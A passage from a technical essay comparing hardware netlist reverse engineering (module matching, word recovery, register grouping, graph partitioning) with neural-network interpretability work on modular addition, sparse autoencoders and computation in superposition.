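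Because the algorithms run independently, one gate can end up in several modules. The multiplexers that read out a memory, for example, might count both as multiplexers and as part of the memory. For a large circuit there can be tens of thousands of overlapping candidates, so a final step chooses among them. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the program keeps module $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $S_i$ be the number of gates in that module. The program solves

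$$\text{maximise } \sum_i S_i x_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \,:\, g \in i} x_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every gate } g.$$

A refined version can keep only part of a module, such as three bits of a five-bit multiplexer when the other two are assigned to a memory.

On eight designs, the algorithms assigned between 45% and 93% of the gates to a recognised module, with the best result on a 16-bit processor. No design took much more than three minutes. The three largest netlists were all above 70% because much of their logic was datapath, with many repeated bitslices. The smaller ones had proportionally more control logic, which is irregular, so the algorithms could match little of it.

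Subramanyan and colleagues also tested their algorithms on a commercial-scale system-on-chip, which combines several functional cores on one piece of silicon. It had 375,090 combinational elements (gates and other parts without memory). Removing buffers, delays and pairs of inverters that cancel out left 168,730. The slower algorithms still could not finish on the whole design, so the researchers divided it up using a datasheet that listed seven cores and the chip's separate reset input for each core. The algorithms then covered 68% of the remaining gates in a little over two hours. Part of that coverage came from a detector written specially for this chip, which found a structure of more than 12,000 gates that reads out a display's memory.

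These percentages measure how many gates have a label, not how much of the chip an analyst understands. Azriel and colleagues warn that control circuits probably hold more information than their small share of the gates suggests, so an algorithm can score well by finding only the regular parts.

Low coverage can still be enough to find a Trojan. Subramanyan and colleagues added a Trojan to an 8051 microcontroller that, after the same XOR instruction runs five times in a row, sets the arithmetic unit's results to zero. Their tool did not look for Trojans specifically, but it reported an extra counter and a block that could force the arithmetic unit's output to zero. They argue that an analyst who saw the counter controlling that block would be suspicious even without knowing what the counter counted.

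### Finding the order of the inputs

Trying every input order works for six inputs but not for a whole module. The 64 inputs of a 32-bit adder can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways. Karadağ and colleagues criticise several methods because they avoid this search by assuming that the analyst already knows which input of the unknown module corresponds to which input of the library part.

An arithmetic circuit's behaviour gives clues to the order of its bits. Low bits affect more outputs than high bits because carries only move upwards. In the 2-bit adder, `w4` can change all three outputs, while `w1` can change only two. Another method is to set one input to 1 and the rest to 0. An adder then outputs a single 1 in the column where that input belongs, so 64 such tests are enough to place every input of a 32-bit adder. Memories and plain registers don't give these clues because they handle every bit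 the same way, and Subramanyan and colleagues could not recover the order of bits in the memories they found.

FPGAs make the problem easier because they contain ready-made carry cells with numbered pins. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (Narayanan, Nathamuni Venkatesan and colleagues, 2023) studies chips in which each cell handles four bits. At each bit, $a \oplus b$ controls a multiplexer. If it is 1, the operand bits differ and the multiplexer passes on the incoming carry. If it is 0, the bits are equal and the multiplexer passes on $a$, which is then the correct carry. The paper's tool follows the carry from cell to cell and works out which function feeds each pin. An XOR of two operands at one pin and a copy of an operand at another indicates addition. For subtraction, one operand arrives inverted and the chain starts with a 1. The pin numbers give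 the order of the bits.

Some chains can both add and subtract. For these, the tool looks for one wire that reaches every position in the chain and works out the chain's function for each value of that wire. Together with methods adapted from ordinary chips, the tool placed 34% to 100% of the elements in real designs into a known operation or module.

### A parts library for neural networks

Interpretability researchers have begun to build a similar library. Two well-known entries are the curve detector, a neuron in an image network that responds to a curved edge at a particular angle, and the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. If "Marta Kovač" appears in a document and "Marta" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Kovač" and makes it more likely as the next word. Researchers can test for an induction head by giving the model a random sequence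 of tokens followed by a copy of it, then checking whether the head, at each token in the copy, attends to the token that came next in the original. This is a functional match on a chosen test input, much like setting one input of an adder to 1.

A library of known components is useful only if different networks contain the same parts. Chip designers reuse adders deliberately, but networks start from random weights, and nobody specifies which mechanism they should learn. According to the universality hypothesis, similar networks trained on similar data nevertheless form similar circuits. The most closely studied test case is modular addition, in which a small network learns to compute the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by a fixed number $p$.

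Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks with $p = 59$ and found two mechanisms. Both begin by placing each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number the network learns during training. A network usually uses several such circles.

The "clock" mechanism, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. It does so with identities such as

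$$\cos(wa + wb) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$

which require the network to multiply something computed from $a$ by something computed from $b$. Attention can do this. The score for each possible answer $c$ is then $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The "pizza" mechanism takes the midpoint between the two positions on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 2 lies in the direction of 12, and the midpoint of 5 and 7 lies in the direction of 6. Both are on the vertical line through the centre, as is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 12. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find out which line the midpoint is closest to. This needs absolute values instead of multiplication, and ordinary neurons can supply them, since $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. The score becomes

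$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \, \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is a weakness because it can prevent a single circle from distinguishing different sums. For example, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the clock. Other circles compensate for this. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it was right 32.8% of the time, but with three circles it reached 91.4%.

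The extra factor also lets us tell the mechanisms apart, because a pizza network's score for the correct answer depends on the distance between $a$ and $b$. Zhong and colleagues measured how independent the score was of this distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.17 for a network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. They classified the first network as a pizza and the second as a clock.

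Hardware analysts would not usually care about this difference. Engineers build adders with several kinds of carry logic, and a functional match labels them all as adders. The two networks also compute the same function, so comparing their answers on all 3,481 pairs of inputs would identify them as the same part. But interpretability researchers want to know how a network gets its answer, which functional matching is designed to ignore.

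### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and plain networks without attention all follow one scheme, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a trained network, neurons that share a circle narrow the answer to numbers that lie close together on that circle. Those numbers are scattered on the other circles, so a few circles are enough to identify the answer. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of $p$.

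They compare this to breadth-first search, which remains the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting nodes in a linked list or a queue. That comparison allows two networks to share an algorithm and still compute its steps differently. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that clock and pizza networks also share their internal representations. In their model, the input to a first-layer neuron is

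$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R).$$

If the two phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are equal, the neurons on a circle together represent a flat disc, the same shape that midpoints fill in the pizza mechanism. If the phases are independent, they represent a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The supposed clock representation matches neither shape. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one clock network and one pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, and found the disc in both, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

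Researchers still use the distinction. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which trained networks to add modulo 31 under different learning rules, obtained values between 0.976 and 0.990 on Zhong and colleagues' scale, well into the clock range. The paper also shows that a good fit alone is poor evidence, because the clock and pizza formulas each account for 81% of the variation in artificial scores of the other kind. The better test was to add the pizza terms to the clock terms, which improved the fit by at most 0.0012 for the trained networks, compared with 0.19 for an artificial pizza.

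These results can both be true, because the scale measures a network's final scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from the first layer. A network can start with a disc or a torus and still produce clock-like final scores. An entry in a parts library therefore has to specify its level of description. "Modular adder built from circles" would match all of these networks, while "adds angles by multiplication" might match few or none.

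Reordering the inputs matters here too. If a neuron's response to $a$ follows $\cos(2\pi \cdot 17a/59)$, it completes 17 cycles as $a$ goes from 0 to 59. Reading its values at 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on, wrapping around at 59, gives a wave with a single cycle, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than twice 59. McCracken and colleagues reorder the inputs in this way for every neuron, and neurons from clock, pizza and plain networks then look alike. This serves the same purpose as choosing a standard input order for a truth table.

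*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the idea to multiplication. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier researchers had found no simple pattern of frequencies in networks trained on modular multiplication. Relabelling the numbers by their exponents turns the task into addition, so the clock analysis applies.

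For matching components, netlists are a better analogy for neural networks than compiled programs are. Software tools that recognise standard library functions often rely on the byte patterns a particular compiler produces. Training runs with different random seeds produce different weights, so a tool for matching network components has to recognise a function even when its implementation and input labels differ, which is what Boolean matching was designed to do.

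### Six bits or thousands of real numbers

The comparison is weaker for listing cuts. Boolean matching works because a few wires determine a gate's output and each wire has only two values. In the modular-addition networks of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, each neuron takes 128 or 256 real numbers as input. Even if each of 128 inputs could only be 0 or 1, the truth table would have about 3 × 10³⁸ rows. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, depends on all 4,096 numbers in the residual stream, so there are no small cuts to list.

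Researchers avoid this problem by tabulating each neuron's value against the task's inputs instead of the neuron's own inputs. With $p = 59$ there are only 3,481 input pairs, so they can record a neuron's value for every pair, find its main frequency and group it with other neurons of the same frequency. This is close to what Subramanyan and colleagues do with bitslices, except that the neurons in a group share a frequency instead of a wire.

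The approach can work in a large model if the task is narrow. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found what amounts to an adder in Llama-3.1-8B. They first searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carried the answer to an addition problem, testing each set by copying its values from one prompt to another and checking whether the answer changed as expected. They then found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, that write mainly to those directions. Switching off these 28 reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

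The model uses the same neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal sum from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14. The model sometimes added correctly but still gave the wrong month. For month questions it got wrong, such as 20 months after October, the copied value produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of trials.

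A program that looks for carry chains would miss this adder. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes only the remainder when the sum is divided by its period. For 18 + 4, the period-2 group indicates an even number and the period-5 group indicates a remainder of 2. No group passes a carry to another, and the groups write to perpendicular directions. Later layers combine their outputs. This method is closer to the remainder scheme described by McCracken and colleagues than to column addition.

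The module's boundary is also less certain than that of an adder in a netlist. Feucht and colleagues chose the 28 neurons by setting a threshold for how strongly a neuron writes to the answer's directions. When only those neurons were active, most of the remaining errors involved two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods. A truth table for a cut describes its gates completely, whatever the rest of the chip is doing, but the tables for these neurons cover only sums and questions about clocks and calendars. The same neurons may do something else on other text, such as a recipe or a contract.

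## Grouping bits into words and neurons into features

Matching parts is easier when the analyst already knows which wires together carry one number. Word recovery finds these groups. A program starts from a flat list of gates and flip-flops and has to work out, for example, that 32 of the flip-flops form one register. The nearest task in interpretability is finding the features that a layer of neurons represents. Olah's software comparison includes the same step, dividing memory into variables.

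### Clues that bits belong together

The word-recovery methods that Karadağ and colleagues review rely mainly on three clues. A chip usually does the same thing to every bit of a word, so the logic feeding each bit should look similar. The bits tend to share control signals, because a register loads or resets all its bits together. The bits also tend to connect to the same registers, since a register takes data from a few other registers and passes it to a few more.

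Any of these cues can mislead. In the 2-bit adder, XOR gates feed the two lower flip-flops of the result, but an OR gate feeds the top one because the top bit is a carry. All three flip-flops share a clock, but every other flip-flop on the chip might use the same one.

Physical position can also help, because related cells are often close together. *Word-Level Structure Identification In FPGA Designs Using Cell Proximity Information* (Nathamuni-Venkatesan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) grouped elements that were both close together and similar in structure. The groupings averaged 0.73 over 13 designs on normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 1 for a perfect match with the known grouping and near 0 for an unrelated one. In one comparison, ignoring location lowered the average from 0.74 to 0.48. Neural networks lack this clue, because two neurons in a layer can swap places, along with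 their weights, without changing what the network computes.

### Following a word through the gates

Once a program has found one word, it can look for others nearby. Wenchao Li, Adrià Gascón and colleagues developed this idea in *WordRev* (2013) and tried it on a chip design of about 400,000 cells. Their program finds candidate words by comparing the shape and function of the logic behind each wire, then checks whether a word's value can travel through the gates to another set of wires. Subramanyan and colleagues built the same check into their tool, which gets its first words from the adders and multiplexers it assembles from bitslices.

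The check is called symbolic word propagation. It simulates the gates with five values instead of two:

- 0 and 1 have their usual meaning.
- D stands for the value of a bit in the starting word, whatever that is.
- Not-D is its inverse.
- X is unknown.

In the simulation, AND(D, 1) is D, AND(X, 1) is X, and AND(D, 0) and AND(X, 0) are both 0. A single run therefore covers every value the word could have.

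Subramanyan and colleagues illustrate the method with a three-bit selector. It outputs the inverse of a word `u` when a control wire `c` is 0, and the inverse of a word `v` when `c` is 1. One way to build it is:

```
n  = NOT(c)
p1 = AND(u1, n)    q1 = AND(v1, c)    z1 = NOR(p1, q1)
p2 = AND(u2, n)    q2 = AND(v2, c)    z2 = NOR(p2, q2)
p3 = AND(u3, n)    q3 = AND(v3, c)    z3 = NOR(p3, q3)
```

Suppose the program has identified only `u1`, `u2` and `u3` as a word. It finds the gates these wires feed and groups the outputs by gate type and input pin. Each wire feeds the first pin of an AND gate, so the program treats the outputs `p1`, `p2` and `p3` as a candidate word. It then looks for possible control wires a short distance upstream of all three gates, and finds `n` and `c`. It sets the bits of `u` to D, tries 0 and 1 on the control wires and puts X everywhere else. When `n` is 1, all three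 candidate wires come out as D, which confirms the word. The same process then leads from `p` to `z`.

| Starting word | `c` | Each `p` | Each `q` | Each `z` | Does the word reach `z`? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `u` | 0 | D | 0 | not-D | Yes, inverted |
| `u` | 1 | 0 | X | X | No |
| `v` | 1 | 0 | D | not-D | Yes, inverted |
| `v` | 0 | X | 0 | X | No |

The program can also work backwards from `z` to find `u` and `v`. In larger circuits it tries the possible control wires three at a time, with eight settings for each trio. Since everything else is X, a setting that works does so regardless of the values elsewhere on the chip.

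Propagation can also carry bit order from one word to another. The carry chain of an adder shows which bit is lowest, and Subramanyan and colleagues could sometimes follow an ordered word from an adder to a register whose bit order they didn't know. *HAL* (2025), a paper on the analysis tool of the same name, describes a plugin that propagates bit order from arithmetic units and shift registers. *Register Aggregation for Hardware Decompilation* (2024) treats grouping flip-flops and ordering them as separate steps.

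### DANA and the flow of data

*DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering* (Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) presents DANA, a program that finds registers without starting from a first word or looking at what the gates compute. It turns the netlist into a graph of flip-flops and replaces the logic between them with arrows, each showing that one flip-flop can affect the next value of another.

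DANA starts with each flip-flop in its own group, then uses nine procedures to merge or split groups. One merges groups that receive data from the same groups, and another splits a group whose members send data to different places. If DANA has already found registers A and B, and eight other flip-flops all receive data from both, those eight become a group. DANA can then use that group to help group the flip-flops it feeds. To prevent unlikely mergers, DANA requires flip-flops in a group to share their clock and control signals and to belong to the same stage in the flow of data.

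No single procedure is reliable, so DANA runs the procedures in every combination of two and counts how often each group appears in the results. Among the groups whose counts are within 10% of the highest, it keeps the one that leaves the fewest flip-flops in groups smaller than eight. It repeats this selection until every flip-flop is in a group, then starts again from the result, stopping when the grouping no longer changes. An analyst who knows from a datasheet that the chip is, for example, a 32-bit processor can set DANA to favour groups of that size.

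Albartus and colleagues tested DANA on nine designs, each synthesised both as an ordinary chip and for an FPGA. NMI ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 without expected sizes and from 0.87 to 0.99 with them. The table gives some of the results for ordinary chips. Purity drops when a group mixes flip-flops from different registers.

| Design | Flip-flops | NMI, purity without sizes | NMI, purity with sizes |
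|---|---|---|---|
| DES encryption | 1,976 | 0.84, 0.48 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| SHA-3 hashing | 2,245 | 0.67, 0.99 | 0.92, 0.99 |
| ibex, a 32-bit processor | 2,354 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.97, 0.96 |
| OpenTitan, a system-on-chip | 22,134 | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.89, 0.91 |

The low scores have different causes. In DES, each of the 16 rounds has a 56-bit key register and two 32-bit data registers, and DANA merged these three into one 120-bit group. In SHA-3, it split one long register into pieces of about 32 bits. Albartus and colleagues argue that an analyst could still have made sense of both results. They also found the encryption and hashing units in OpenTitan from the sizes and connections of the registers alone, and narrowed the search for the processor's program counter from about 22,000 flip-flops to 17 registers.

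There are two reasons to be cautious about DANA's scores. They were measured against groupings taken from the names designers had given the flip-flops, which only approximate the correct answer. Karadağ and colleagues, who reran published tools for their survey, also list DANA among those whose key results they could not reproduce. They blame most such failures on missing netlists, data or scoring tools, so the scores are unconfirmed but not contradicted.

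In an experiment with DANA, merging or splitting groups by the shape of the logic between flip-flops made the results worse on virtually all designs, although similar logic is one of the three standard clues. Efe and colleagues used the other two clues in 2026. Their program repeatedly separates flip-flops that differ in their enable signals, their connections to the chip's inputs and outputs, or their dependence on other groups, until the groups stop changing.

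### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap on the same neurons, no way of sorting the neurons into groups will separate them. Researchers therefore look for directions, and since 2023 their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that they train on the activations of the model they want to understand. It converts an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

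$$f = \max(0,\; W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where the columns of $W_d$ have length 1. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises using many entries of $f$ at once. Each column of $W_d$ is a candidate feature direction, and $f_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current input. Together the columns form a dictionary, usually with many more entries than the layer has neurons.

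The earlier example of three features on two neurons shows why this can work. The three directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the second feature is present, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary made of the two neurons' axes needs two entries to rebuild it, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87 and a total penalty of 1.37λ. A dictionary that includes the feature's direction needs only one entry, with a penalty of λ. Training therefore pushes the dictionary towards the true directions, provided the data contain enough examples of each feature.

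A related tool, the transcoder, predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, again using only a few active entries. Researchers can therefore substitute it for the block when they trace how one feature leads to another.

These tools have produced very large dictionaries. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites Anthropic's work identifying about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in images and in text in several languages. Anthropic's researchers thought their list was probably still orders of magnitude too short.

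The rebuilt activations also lose information. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with those rebuilt by a 16-million-entry autoencoder. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Explaining every entry in such a dictionary would still leave unexplained the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

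Results from 2025 raised doubts about the features that sparse autoencoders find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on a Llama model from different random starting points and found that only about 30% of the features in a large dictionary recurred. DANA, by contrast, returns the same registers each time it runs on the same netlist. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a simple classifier on the raw activations detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than classifiers on autoencoder features, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and the team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

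Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) raise a different objection in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. A graph traced with autoencoders or transcoders shows which features influenced which on one input, but not the general rule that connects them or how the weights carry out that rule. By late 2026, as an earlier section described, Anthropic's team had also turned away from explaining models completely through such components, and Tigges and colleagues were getting useful descriptions from ordinary neurons. Dictionaries can still suggest what a model represents, but there is little reason to treat one as the list of variables the model uses.

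### One module per gate

Each flip-flop belongs to one register, so eight flip-flops can form at most eight registers. Words on ordinary wires can overlap a little, as when a circuit uses both a 32-bit word and its low byte, but the shared wires carry the same bits in both words. Features are directions in activation space, and eight neurons can represent more than eight of them. The same activation of one neuron can be evidence for different features, depending on the other neurons' activations.

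Compiled programs are arguably closer to neural networks than netlists are in how they share storage. A compiler often keeps several variables in the same processor register at different times, and a decompiler separates them by following the instructions that write and read each value. In superposition, features that are seldom active together similarly share neurons. But two of these features can sometimes be active at once, and a network has no instructions that mark where one use of a neuron ends and another begins.

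Hardware tools often assume in their final step that modules don't overlap. Subramanyan and colleagues, for example, use an integer program that allows each gate in at most one module. The program can either maximise coverage or cover a required number of gates with as few modules as possible, which gives the analyst less to read. When it splits a module, it must keep at least two of the bits and any gates that all the bits share.

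Allowing each gate to belong to only one module loses little coverage on real chips. However, this step can discard a module that would have revealed a Trojan, so Subramanyan and colleagues also show their Trojan results from before it.

On neurons in superposition, the rule does much more damage. Call the three features in the example A, B and C. A uses only the first neuron, while B and C use both. The program must solve

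$$\text{maximise } x_A + 2x_B + 2x_C \quad \text{such that} \quad x_A + x_B + x_C \le 1, \quad x_B + x_C \le 1.$$

At best, it can keep either B or C. Either choice covers both neurons, for a coverage score of 100%, but loses two of the three features. Splitting modules could save A and B by giving them one neuron each, but would leave no neuron for C.

A shared budget would suit neural networks better. Scherlis and colleagues, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), measure what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself. For a feature with direction $v_i$, the fraction is

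$$C_i = \frac{(v_i \cdot v_i)^2}{\sum_j (v_i \cdot v_j)^2}.$$

In the example, each feature's share is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds, and the three shares add up to 2, the number of neurons. In general, the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. This limit can be used to check a proposed set of features, but not to find one.

### Logic gates spread over many neurons

The example so far only stores features, but a network also has to compute with them. Theorists have shown that it can do this without giving any feature its own neuron. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts with a layer that has to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs. The obvious design uses a separate neuron for each pair, like the single-neuron AND shown earlier, so 1,000 inputs would require 499,500 neurons.

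If only a few inputs are on at a time, far fewer neurons are enough. Each neuron receives a random selection of the inputs, all with weight 1, and subtracts 1 from the total, so it is active whenever at least two of its inputs are on. The AND of inputs 1 and 2 is then approximately the average output of all the neurons that receive both. If there are 20 such neurons and only inputs 1 and 2 are on, all 20 output 1 and the average is 1. If only inputs 1 and 7 are on, a neuron in this set is active only if it also receives input 7. If one neuron does, the average is 0.05, which is close enough to 0.

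For a given accuracy, the number of neurons this takes grows only as a power of $\log m$, where $m$ is the number of inputs. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$. In deep circuits small errors build up, so Hänni and colleagues add a layer after each layer of gates to correct them. This raises the number of neurons needed to roughly $m^{2/3}$ per layer.

Adler and Shavit proved a lower limit on the number of neurons a network needs when its inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. The weights have to encode which $m$ pairs the network should combine, which takes on the order of $m \log m$ bits. A layer of $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, $n$ must be at least about $\sqrt{m \log m}$. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit. A layer of $n$ neurons can represent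 a number of features exponential in $n$, but can compute only about $n^2/\log n$.

Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extended the idea from single gates to whole small networks in *Circuits in Superposition*, a post from 2024. Their error calculations for several layers were wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a corrected design. It packs $T$ small networks, each $d$ neurons wide, into one network $D$ neurons wide. If at most $z$ of them are active at once, then, ignoring logarithms, the largest possible $T$ is about

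$$\frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}.$$

Doubling the width of the large network therefore makes room for about four times as many small ones.

The design copies each small neuron onto several large neurons, $S$ in total, and reads it back by averaging them. Two small neurons from different networks may share at most one large neuron, so either can disturb the other's average by at most $1/S$ of its own value. This rule limits how much any two parts can share, whereas the integer program for chips forbids sharing. The worst errors would be missed by a one-layer experiment because they appear from the second layer onwards, when signals that leaked into inactive networks return to the active ones.

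Researchers still debate whether training produces anything like this. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced a small test model that seems to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the model's good performance to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training task. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

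Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a version of the model on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square, which penalizes neglecting any one function more heavily. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) they report that each feature in the trained network had a code, a small set of neurons that overlaps with the sets of other features. Networks with codes they designed by hand came within 10 to 20% of the trained network's error, which is good evidence that they had understood it. But training doesn't always find sparse solutions. The theoretical designs generally rely on most weights being zero, while *Compressed Computation* (2025), which trained a small network to compute ANDs of pairs, found dense circuits.

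Evidence from language models is less direct. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments in which perturbing a model's activations gave signs of error correction for particular features. Computation in superposition would need this kind of error correction.

### What a word-finding algorithm would return

The standard clues are useless on Hänni and colleagues' AND layer. Every neuron sums a random selection of inputs and subtracts 1, so a search for similar logic would put the whole layer in one group. A search for shared neighbours would leave nearly every neuron on its own, because hardly any two selections match exactly. In a dense trained layer, where almost no weight is zero, all the neurons have the same neighbours, so DANA's method would return the layer itself, which the analyst already knew about.

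Control signals might be more useful. *Rotations in Superposition*, which tests the small-network design with hand-written weights, suggests that language models compute on/off indicators separately from the circuits they control. It cites a single first-layer neuron in GPT-2 small that detects a known entity and so controls whether the model looks up facts about it. Such a signal would resemble a register's enable wire, but an analyst would have to find which neurons it enables.

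Symbolic word propagation fails for a different reason. Suppose a neuron in the AND layer receives 30 inputs. If one is D, another is 1 and the remaining 28 are 0, the output is $\max(0, D + 1 - 1)$, which is D. If any of the 28 is X, the output is X. In the selector, fixing one control wire was enough to let the word through, but here the program would have to assume that nearly every other input is off. That is usually true when the network runs, because features are sparse, but this sparsity is a property of the data and does not appear in the weights.

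The correct answer for this layer is a large set of overlapping groups, one for each pair of inputs. The neuron with 30 inputs belongs to 435 of these groups, but the integer program would keep at most one of them.

An algorithm that allows overlaps can do better, and Adler, Alistarh and Shavit's method is the closest equivalent of word recovery for networks in superposition. It reads features from the signs of the weights, without running the network. In their introductory example, a layer computes three ANDs, one of them between inputs 3 and 6. Both inputs have a weight of 1 to neurons 4 and 10 and a weight of 0 to all the others. Because their columns in the weight matrix are identical, an analyst can tell that the layer combines them and at which neurons. DANA uses the same clue of shared destinations. If input 3 also takes part in a second AND, its column will include the weights to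 the neurons used for that AND as well. The two columns will then differ, and the analyst has to look for neurons they have in common.

Adler and colleagues found codes of this kind in small networks after ordinary training, much more often than expected by chance. They recovered the whole computation from the weights of some networks. As they gave networks more complicated formulas to learn, the codes no longer fit and accuracy broke down. Most of the evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer that compute Boolean formulas. For deeper networks, they propose treating each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, one that decodes the previous layer's features and one that writes them in the codes the next layer needs. They have only preliminary results for this approach.

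Even a complete list of codes could include features that the network doesn't use. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights contains a readable AND for every pair of its inputs before any training. They conclude that researchers should be cautious when estimating how many autoencoder features a model uses. Someone who found one of these ANDs in a trained model would still have to check whether any later layer uses it.

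## Dividing a netlist or a network into modules by its connections

Words and features are small units. To explain a whole chip, an analyst also needs its larger blocks, such as a processor core or an encryption unit, and can look for them without knowing what any gate computes. Methods for doing this usually assume that connections are denser inside a module than between the module and the rest of the circuit. Karadağ and colleagues find this assumption in several studies, and Johanna Baehr stated it on a 2019 conference slide as "Submodules are more interconnected".

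Chip design gives some reason to assume that a module has more connections within itself than to the rest of the circuit. A designer gives each module a fixed list of inputs and outputs, and everything inside communicates with the rest of the chip through them. A 32-bit multiplier, for example, can contain thousands of gates but have only 64 input wires and 64 output wires. Nobody sets such boundaries within a neural network, so for networks the assumption is a guess about what training produces.

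### Scoring a division

To compare divisions, an analyst treats the netlist or network as a graph and scores how well its edges fit the proposed groups. The normalised cut, or n-cut, is

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{c} \frac{\text{cut}(c)}{\text{vol}(c)}.$$

Here cut(c) is the total weight of the edges that leave group c. The volume vol(c) adds up the weights of the edges at each node in the group, so an edge with both ends inside counts twice. A low score means few connections leave the groups.

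Suppose a graph consists of two triangles, *abc* and *def*, joined by one edge from *c* to *d*. The nodes of each triangle have 2, 2 and 3 edges, so its volume is 7, and one edge leaves it. Dividing the graph into its triangles gives an n-cut of 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Cutting off node *a* alone gives 2/2 + 2/12, or about 1.17. If the score were only the number of edges cut, the best split of a netlist would often separate a single gate connected by one wire. The n-cut discourages this because all of that gate's connections leave its group, which adds 1 to the score.

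Modularity compares the edges inside groups with the number expected by chance:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{\text{vol}(c)}{2m}\right)^2 \right].$$

$L_c$ is the weight of the edges inside group c, and m is the total for the graph. The squared term is the share expected inside the group if every node kept its number of edges but the edges were connected at random. For the two triangles, 6/7 of the edges are inside groups and the expected share is 1/2, so Q is about 0.36. Putting everything in one group gives 0, so an algorithm can use modularity to choose the number of groups. A single group always has a perfect n-cut of 0, so the n-cut needs the number of groups to be set in advance.

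### Spectral clustering

Nobody knows a fast algorithm that always finds the division with the lowest n-cut. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem, in which each node $i$ gets a number $u_i$ instead of a group label, and connected nodes should get similar numbers. It minimises

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{edges } ij} w_{ij}(u_i - u_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i u_i^2},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of an edge and $d_i$ is the total weight at node $i$. Giving every node the same number would make this zero, so the method also requires the numbers, weighted by $d_i$, to sum to zero.

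Standard linear algebra solves this problem exactly. If A is the matrix of edge weights and D is the diagonal matrix of the $d_i$, the answer is the eigenvector of $D^{-1}(D - A)$ with the second-smallest eigenvalue. For the two triangles, scaled so that the largest entry is 1, it is:

| *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
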